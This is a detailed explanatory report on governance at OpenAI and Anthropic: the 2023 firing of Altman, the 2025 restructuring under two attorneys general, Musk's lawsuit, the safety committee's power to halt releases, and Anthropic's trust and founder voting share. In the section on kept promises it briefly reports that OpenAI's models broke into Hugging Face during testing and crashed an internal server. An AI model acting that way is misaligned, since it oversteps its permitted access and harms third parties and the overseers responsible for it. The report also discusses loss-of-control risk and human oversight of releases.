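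A longer public statement from the board might not have been enough to make Altman's dismissal last. Some executives already knew about the complaints against him. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, yet by Sunday she was working to bring Altman back. The directors could not easily have published the memo, because Altman would have answered it and Sutskever had not checked its claims with the people best placed to confirm them. Much of the case against Altman has since become public, some of it under oath, and he is still chief executive. That is only weak evidence about 2023, because the directors are now different and the company is far richer.

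Defenders of the structure can argue that it worked. The directors kept Altman and Brockman off the board, kept one of their own members on it, and obtained an inquiry. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit company and had offered jobs to the entire staff, received only a non-voting observer. By March 2024 the board had three more experienced directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The nonprofit also kept control of the business. Stokel-Walker notes that after the October 2025 restructuring it could still appoint and remove every director of the for-profit company.

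But these gains were small compared with what the directors had given up. They could have ordered an inquiry in October, while they still had their seats, and chosen who ran it. Instead, two new directors ran the inquiry that followed. Bloomberg News had reported during the crisis that one of them, Taylor, was on investors' own list of candidates, though Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt either director's independence. Altman rejoined the board less than four months after his dismissal.

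What the new directors learned from the inquiry is also disputed. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes The New Yorker's report that Altman believed all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on it. A person the magazine interviewed called this "an absolute, outright lie". Mowshowitz considers the investigation mostly fake. That view is hard to reconcile with the 30,000 documents and the findings that partly favoured the old board, but outsiders cannot judge without the report. What happened to the directors who dismissed Altman may also deter future directors from doing the same.

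The best explanation of the outcome is that employees and investors had the final say. Nobody changed a bylaw or won a court order between Friday and Tuesday, but 97% of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs. The directors still had the right to choose the chief executive, but if they held out, OpenAI might soon have had too few staff to operate. Microsoft could also have withheld the computing power that OpenAI's technology ran on, which Fortune called its "even bigger trump card".

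Neither the staff nor Microsoft could have reversed Altman's dismissal alone. Without the staff, Microsoft would have hired only two executives and a few researchers. Several hundred employees threatened to resign, but without Microsoft's offer they would have had no new employer lined up. The employees' letter also does not show what each signatory wanted. Some were loyal to Altman, many had shares to sell, and Toner said that employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support him. Money does not explain every signature. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity, though he put his stake at about $7 billion by 2026, according to ABC7 News.

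The staff and investors also overruled the board on one question, who should run the company. They cared far more about that than they would about most board decisions, and 745 signatures against a two-month delay to a model would probably be much harder to get.

The directors could still have refused to reinstate Altman. Sutskever testified in a deposition that when executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with it. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think they were in them. A board whose duty is to humanity rather than to shareholders must be able to close the company if it becomes dangerous enough, though many people found Toner's remark shocking. Microsoft's offer weakened her case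 for closing OpenAI that week, because most of the same people would probably have gone on building the same kind of models at Microsoft, where OpenAI's directors had no authority.

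## OpenAI since 2025: the Foundation, two attorneys general and the courts

In 2023, OpenAI's directors owed their duty to humanity, and state attorneys general had the clearest right of any outsiders to enforce it. When OpenAI later tried to take its business out of the nonprofit's control, the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to leave the nonprofit in charge. They also obtained written promises about safety.

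### Why a charity answers to an attorney general

Shareholders can sue directors who betray them, but a charity's beneficiaries often don't know they are beneficiaries, and few have enough at stake to hire a lawyer. State law therefore makes a public official responsible for holding the directors to account on their behalf. In Delaware, the elected attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, who is also elected, supervises any charity that holds assets or does business in the state, wherever it is incorporated, so OpenAI answers to both.

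*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, explains how California loosened this rule. Before 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust, which is property that the recipient must use for the charitable purpose it was given for. The state's Supreme Court then also let trustees and others with a "special interest" sue, partly because an attorney general cannot in practice pursue every case. It still barred the general public from suing, to protect charities from harassment.

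A private person can also ask California's attorney general for permission to sue on the state's behalf. The office refused Musk's request in April 2025. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) reports the office's reasons: the request did not serve Californians' overall interest, and Musk seemed to want the charity's assets for his own use. When he asked again, the office answered, "There is no statutory basis for reconsideration," as quoted in MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025). Voters cannot order an attorney general to sue, though they can replace one who declines to act.

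### From the first plan to the settlement

For years, Sam Altman had thought about ending the nonprofit's control. In February 2022 he shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found evidence that one of the plan's aims was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control".

In December 2024 OpenAI publicly proposed turning its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit giving up control in exchange for a valuable block of shares, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review in October 2024 in response to news of the plan. The Markup (2025) reported that Meta, a competitor, had urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the conversion, arguing that startups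 could otherwise enjoy a nonprofit's tax status until they began to make money. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would control the new corporation after all. The Delaware Department of Justice credits this change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The department hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to help judge whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. California signed a memorandum with the nonprofit on 27 October, and the next day Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection and OpenAI announced the new structure.

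The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control but gave up its claim to everything the business earned above the investors' capped returns. That claim might never have paid out, since the caps added up to more than $250 billion. In exchange it received ordinary shares, which it can start to draw on much sooner.

### What OpenAI promised the two states

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has 28 clauses. Delaware's statement contains nearly all the same promises. According to a comparison by Not For Private Gain (2026), the only promises missing from Delaware's statement concern keeping OpenAI's headquarters in California and using the charitable assets it holds there to benefit Californians.

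The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group. It can also remove them, although the memorandum doesn't describe that power as "sole" or say who else might share it. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors, or weaken the Class N rights. These protections last as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give up those shares.

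On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, they must balance those interests against others, as directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation do. How far the mission-only rule reaches depends on what counts as safety and security, and OpenAI has not published a definition. The price of a subscription is presumably a business matter, but a decision to cut two weeks of testing because a competitor is about to launch could be described as a business matter or a safety matter.

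The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and the company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend every meeting of that board and its committees, and receives the same papers as the directors. OpenAI also had a year to name a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board.

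The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days start only when the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Material changes to the committee's authority also require advance notice, but the memorandum sets no minimum period. An attorney general who opposes a proposed change cannot veto it and would have to go to court.

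The memorandum sets no fines or automatic penalties. If OpenAI breaks a promise, the attorney general can take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The state's agreement not to object to the restructuring depends on OpenAI's information having been accurate and complete, and the state reserved all its other rights. Neither side can end the agreement alone, but a future attorney general and OpenAI could agree to end it, and the text doesn't require them to ask anyone else first.

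### Who holds the shares and the seats

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3% (26% × 730/852), worth roughly $190 billion.

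This dilution does not affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N shares. The Foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. It can therefore lose a great deal of money by halting a successful model, although its directors' duty is to the mission, not the size of its endowment.

In September 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors. Nine of them also sat on the company's board: Bret Taylor (who chairs both), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance".

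The other two serve only the Foundation. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the board and the committee that September, some weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. He also advises CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, and the Foundation says he will recuse himself in that role from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

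In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

### If the committee objects to a release

Suppose that on a Monday Altman approves a model for launch on Friday, and the committee thinks the safeguards are too weak.

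The committee can tell the company to wait. Altman, as chief executive, cannot overrule it, and the memorandum gives the company's board no power to do so. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back.

If Altman launched the model anyway, the company would probably be in breach of its contract with the Foundation. The Foundation could sue, or it could replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him. For either step, the committee would need support from the rest of the Foundation's board. If the board decides by simple majority, six of its eleven directors must agree. Kolter and Christiano have two of those votes, and nine of the eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

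Altman would do better to try to change the committee within the rules. The Foundation's board defined the committee's powers in a written resolution in 2024 and could presumably narrow them or replace the committee's members. The memorandum names Kolter as chair only at the time of the restructuring. Narrowing the committee's powers would require notice to California, but replacing a member apparently would not. Altman would need five other directors to vote with him.

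On safety questions, those directors owe their duty to the mission whichever board they are sitting on, so a vote to remove a committee member to keep a launch date on schedule would be hard to defend in court. An attorney general could sue them. Kolter or Christiano could probably sue too, even if the other nine had outvoted them, under the California rule that lets trustees enforce a charity's purposes.

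The nine directors who serve on both boards therefore do not have to choose between two legal duties in a dispute over safety. But once they have heard management's case for a launch at one meeting, and perhaps approved it, they are unlikely to reconsider it from scratch at another. The two organisations are also hard to tell apart. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf, and the for-profit company's chief compliance officer helps train the shared directors in their duties to each organisation.

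The committee's objection should be enough to stop the launch if it comes before Friday. After that, the remedies are a board vote or a lawsuit, and neither attorney general can withdraw a model without a court order.

### How OpenAI has kept its promises

All of this assumes that the committee knows there is something to object to. In its September 2026 assessment, Not For Private Gain used public information to rate OpenAI on 20 commitments. It found that OpenAI had kept five and presumed it was keeping eight more, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. It rated three "potentially noncompliant" and the other four partial, uncertain or undecided.

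| Commitment | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | Compliant | It still holds the Class N shares |
| Committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
| Committee has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | The contract is not public |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face breach and other incidents |
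| Company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No known staff for oversight |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Directors' commercial ties |
| A second director serves only the Foundation | To be determined | Christiano had not yet joined |
| Company reports yearly on its mission | To be determined | The first report was not yet due |

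The evidence for the rating on the mission is weak. The group points to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and three days later, after a patch, the company resumed its cyber evaluations. These were bad safety decisions, but they do not show that any director put profit ahead of the mission. It is unclear whether anyone had even told the committee. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

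The finding on staff is more serious. The committee's members are part-time directors. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, had announced none to help the committee oversee the company, and still had no chief executive of its own. Yet if the committee is short of staff, the Foundation's directors already have the power to fix that, because under the memorandum the Foundation's board decides any disagreement with the company about what resources the Foundation reasonably needs.

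They may not see oversight as their job. At the Musk trial a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit employed anyone for AI safety research. Taylor answered that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit, which oversees the company, a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so he may not have been thinking of oversight, but his answer is still some evidence of how he sees the nonprofit's role.

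The company's board decides which of its own members are independent. Six of the ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs the bank BNY, both OpenAI customers, and Taylor's company Sierra builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. None of them is an employee, and under a narrow definition every director except Altman counts as independent.

Not For Private Gain considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, which matters when weighing its doubts. OpenAI has since dealt with one of them by appointing Christiano. The OpenAI Foundation said in its announcement that its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders could do that more easily if OpenAI published the committee's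 contract, the resolution that defines its powers and the reasons for the two delays.

### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a Harvard doctoral candidate, worry instead that a mission board could use its powers too boldly. Gioino (2026) summarises their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, and interviews Fried in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

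When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states pulled pension money out of Unilever. Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand, which the directors had tried to prevent. It later spun off its ice cream business.

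Fried and Reiter argue that such guardians can both hurt investors and set back their own cause. They see this pattern at OpenAI, where three of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 lost their seats while he kept his job. Fried told Gioino that today's directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon, but he thinks a structure has to work with whoever holds the seats decades from now.

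The comparison is useful but limited, because Gioino counts only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, and the third, Anthropic, had not yet been tested. The fall in Unilever's shares also had other possible causes, including an unpopular bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer business in January 2022. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's belonged to a subsidiary whose parent could sell the brand over their objections, whereas the Foundation controls OpenAI's company and cannot itself be sold.

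Fried's argument is strongest on what happens after a clash. If investors dislike the Foundation's powers and OpenAI struggles to list its shares at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. California's memorandum allows for that. A committee that wants to keep its power to halt a release may therefore be reluctant to use it on anything investors care about. This reluctance would explain the lack of pushback Kolter described just as well as the company's respect for its overseers would, and outsiders have no good way to tell which explanation is right.

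### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit tested whether anyone besides an attorney general can enforce OpenAI's mission. He gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued, arguing that he gave the money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and open source. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of breaking that trust and Microsoft of helping them.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case went on, because it was a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She added that if they had, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs" (Fortune, 2025).

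OpenAI then tried to end the case before trial by arguing that Musk had no right to sue. It contended that a donor has no special interest in a gift once he has made it. It also pointed out that most of the money had passed through intermediaries, chiefly donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose managers legally own what donors put in. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both arguments in January 2026. The judge relied on a 2005 California case in which a donor who had endowed a medical professorship could sue the university's foundation for breaking the terms of the gift. She also cited the current Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of the law, which lists the person who created a charitable trust among those who may enforce it. She thought that barring everyone who gives through intermediaries from suing would make a large share of charitable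 trusts much harder to enforce. OpenAI's incorporation in Delaware didn't help it, because it had built up its assets and done its work in California.

The ruling left open whether a trust existed, which was to be decided at trial. A gift to a charity can create a trust if it is made for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk's money had come with no strings attached (Michigan Public, 2026).

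The jurors never decided whether Musk was right that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. They heard three weeks of testimony, deliberated for less than two hours and stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed. Musk promised to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

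If Musk had won, the judge could have ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion. He had also asked her to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. One donor's lawsuit might therefore have undone a structure that two attorneys general had spent a year negotiating. California's memorandum would not have prevented this, since it leaves the outcome of other lawsuits open.

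The January ruling slightly widens the group of people who can enforce OpenAI's mission. It is one federal judge's reading of California law, and California courts need not follow it. It helps only donors who attached a specific purpose to their gifts, and for most of them the deadline to sue over OpenAI's 2019 turn to investors has probably passed. Members of the public who think the Foundation is neglecting its mission still have to persuade one of its directors or an attorney general to go to court.

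## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' voting share

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, whereas Anthropic gave a similar job to outsiders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and elect four of its seven directors. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, it gave a company owned by seven of its founders 50.1% of the votes on most other questions that go to shareholders. The founders can therefore win any general shareholder vote, but the trust still chooses most of the board.

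### The trust as designed in 2023

Directors answer to shareholders, and companies often pay them in shares. In its 2023 announcement of the trust, Anthropic argued that these incentives were not enough for AI, because it expected the technology to affect the public unusually strongly, for instance through national security risks or economic disruption. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation let directors weigh those effects but did not make them answer to the public. The trust was meant to be "a different kind of stockholder" that would judge directors on public benefit as well as profit.

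Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, as its designers Morley and colleagues explain. Its trustees must pursue the public benefit named in Anthropic's charter, whereas most trusts hold property for particular people. No member of the public is a beneficiary, so none can sue the trustees for neglecting that purpose. The trust agreement lets Anthropic enforce the purpose, along with groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, so the parties who can sue the trustees are the ones the trustees are meant to restrain.

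Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was chair. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, for one-year terms. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees but do not need their consent. OpenAI's board also chose its own members in 2023, but it could dismiss the chief executive itself, while Anthropic's trustees can only elect directors who might do so.

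The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, which is much more than an ordinary Delaware shareholder can demand. Anthropic may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable effort. It must also warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

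At first the trust could elect one of five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, giving the trust a majority within four years. Anthropic said it chose this gradual start because it wanted to be able to correct mistakes in an untried design and thought a young company works best with few people to consult.

The design allowed three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. They could also agree on a change with the directors, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, presumably because they would then be negotiating with a board they had mostly chosen. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and made the required supermajority grow as the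 trust became more powerful.

### How the trust got its majority, and lost it

Anthropic's early investment documents from 2021 provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023, but the first director the trust chose, Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, joined only in 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority for the first time on 14 April, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other three were Kreps, Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft.

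The majority lasted about a month, until Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still empty in late October, which left the trust's directors with three of the six votes. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. As loops reads the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have decided a release date that summer if the board had split evenly over it.

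The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat. Anthropic described them as electing a majority of the board. They had the right to do so throughout, but for at least five months the directors they had elected did not make up a majority.

### Who votes on what since the listing

In August 2026, Weinberg and Pau reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Anthropic was preparing shares with extra votes to protect its founders from outside pressure. Anthropic gave the details in October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The filing describes five classes of common stock.

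| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Nothing |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No end date reported |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | Fewer than three founders left for 90 days, or the founders' own choice after ten years |
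| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four directors | No expiry date, but shareholders can reportedly abolish the trust |

The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, which include electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders can therefore fill all three seats. They cannot remove the trust's four directors, because the Class T share carries that right.

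The Class F share belongs to Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah through their company. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since its founding and is often listed as a co-founder, but he has no say in the vote (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). The seven decide by majority, so any four of them control the vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

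Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Four founders can outvote everyone else while together owning about 5% of the company, based on a rough count of 18 billion total shares. Issuing more stock does not dilute the Class F share, and the founders will not lose votes on it if they keep their pledge to give away 80% of their equity.

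If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose only six founders remain at the company and they divide three to three on a proposal that Class A holders favour by 60 to 40. The Class F share then adds 30.06 percentage points in favour and 20.04 against, and the proposal passes with 60% overall. Class A holders therefore decide the outcome, so dividing the founders would be a more effective way to defeat them than buying more stock.

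The Class F share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company for a period of 90 days. The founders can also choose to give it up starting ten years after the listing. In the meantime, each founder may name a ranked list of successors. The list is confidential, so outsiders cannot know who would replace a founder who left.

The trust would remain after the founders' share was gone, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects it to run Anthropic at that point. The board would also then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. If the trust's share disappeared too, public shareholders would elect every director, but replacing a majority would take two annual elections. Anthropic has long worried about AI falling into the wrong hands, and companies once used such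 staggered terms to stop hostile takeovers.

Anthropic tells Class A buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Amazon, with 14.6% of the stock after the listing, and Google, with 13.4%, have no general vote, although both have other kinds of influence as suppliers. But the listing made it easier for smaller investors to sue the directors over the public benefit, because the $2 million threshold for listed companies now applies. That is about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83.

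### When one of the trust's seats is in dispute

The trust can fill three of its four seats with whomever it likes, but different rules apply to the fourth, the "designated" director. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for that seat or the designated director's removal without cause, meaning without an accusation of misconduct. In either case, the committee can put the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers, and they appear to serve that purpose here.

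The nominating committee, which can contest the trust's choice, is not independent of the founders, because Daniela Amodei sits on it. Stock exchange rules would normally forbid that, but KSL explains that Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies", and that Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's voting power over the board.

Suppose the trustees come to think that Dario Amodei is taking reckless risks and want a board that will replace him. That takes four of the seven votes. The three directors elected by the founders' share will probably support him, and the trustees are sure of only three seats. They nominate a critic of Amodei for the vacant designated seat, the committee refuses to approve the nominee, and the employees vote. If the employees support the trustees, the board can remove Amodei by the end of the week. If they don't, the seat stays empty for the time being, the board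 splits three to three, and Amodei keeps his job. He could not break that tie, because he would have a conflict of interest. He would have no such conflict in a dispute over a release date, and could break a tie in favour of the launch if the new charter kept the old rule on ties.

The trustees could fare worse if someone who had come to side with the founders already held the designated seat. The trustees would have to remove that director first. If the committee objected and the employees agreed, the founders would have four votes to the trust's three.

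Mowshowitz concludes that the founders, with the employees' help, can overrule the trust. This is true if the board already leans toward the founders. If the seat is empty, the founders and employees can block the trust's candidate but have no reported right to fill the seat themselves, so the likely result is a long argument followed by a compromise candidate. Some board decisions also need more than a simple majority, as Gioino notes, so the trust might lose those votes even with all four of its directors.

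Employees decided the outcome at OpenAI in 2023 by threatening to leave, although they had no formal right to vote. Anthropic has given its staff a formal vote on one narrow question, and only when the committee raises it. This vote could help the trustees as easily as the founders. Many employees joined Anthropic because of its promises about safety, and the co-founders do not receive employee shares. But the staff also depend on the company for their salaries, and many of them know its executives much better than they know the trustees.

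### Whether shareholders can abolish the trust

The strongest doubts about the trust concern the failsafe. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic was asking the public to rely on a body whose rules it had not published. Shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, but nobody outside the company knew how many of them would have to agree. He wrote that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the shareholders disliked. A related worry was that an investor could buy enough shares to abolish the trust, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell at a higher price.

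The designers had already explained why they wanted an override. Morley and colleagues present it as a protection for shareholders against the trustees, who could otherwise misuse their powers with nobody able to correct them. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and thought that such arrangements were rarely right the first time. Both points are reasonable. A self-selecting group of five with unlimited control over a company worth more than a trillion dollars would be a poor final overseer. But the designers' explanation does not address Stein-Perlman's concern, which was more about the secrecy of the override's size and terms than about its existence.

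Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who criticised OpenAI's structure, considers Anthropic's the better model because of the override, which Gioino calls a "kill switch". On this view, trustees who know that investors can remove them will probably back down before a clash becomes ruinous, so they can push the company in a certain direction "but they can't go too far". Fried and Stein-Perlman largely agree about how the override works but disagree about whether a trust that gives way to determined investors is a success or a failure.

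The sources disagree on where the override is. Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and the other main contracts all used the same amendment procedures. loops read the September 2026 version of the charter and found no way for shareholders to overrule the trust. That version let Anthropic turn the trust's share into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes, so loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement. Both accounts may be right, since Anthropic has amended its charter more than once.

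According to 凤凰网, a second-hand source, the trust lasts until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it steps aside with the board's approval. The term "ordinary shareholders" is ambiguous.

If the 85% is a share of all general votes, including the founders' Class F votes, public shareholders could never abolish the trust alone, because together they would have only 49.9%. The founders, with 50.1%, could block abolition. They could not abolish the trust alone either, but they would need only another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. If the founders were deadlocked and the usual rule applied, the Class F votes would be split in the same proportion as the rest, so 85% of the Class A votes would be enough.

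If only Class A shares count, the founders fall just short of an automatic veto. Together they own about 1.7 billion of roughly 12.4 billion Class A shares, or nearly 14%, and blocking the vote takes just over 15%, so they would need only a few allies. If they gave away 80% of their stock, their share would fall to about 3%. To abolish the trust, they would have to win over the holders of more than four fifths of the other Class A shares.

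On either reading, the outside investors who worried Stein-Perlman are now a much smaller threat to the trust. Amazon and Google hold shares without a general vote, and an investor who bought every Class A share on the market would still need the founders' support, at least until the founders had given away most of their stock. The founders are now in a stronger position than any investor was in 2024. If their Class F votes count, they and the holders of 70% of the Class A votes could together strip the trust of its powers whenever they wanted, and the public might well accept this if the trust had just delayed a profitable model.

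This also weakens the defence Fried gave in June 2026, before the founders had their voting share. He expected the trustees to stay moderate for fear of the investors. If the founders can veto any use of the override, the trustees have more reason to fear the founders, two of whom run the company the trust oversees.

The filing settles some older questions. The trust can elect a majority of directors, this right has no expiry date, and the founders' 50.1% voting share does not let them take over the trust's seats. Shortly before the filing, on 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. A voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party was not public either, and loops thought it might commit the trust to choosing directors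 in certain ways. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by publishing both the trust agreement and the voting agreement in full.

### What the trustees have done

Of the first five trustees, only Shah remains. In October 2026 he served with Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, and one seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the current membership supports his view. None of the four has spent a career on the problem of controlling advanced AI, as Christiano had. The trust has made similar choices for Anthropic's board, selecting capable people who have mostly run large companies. Two of them, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

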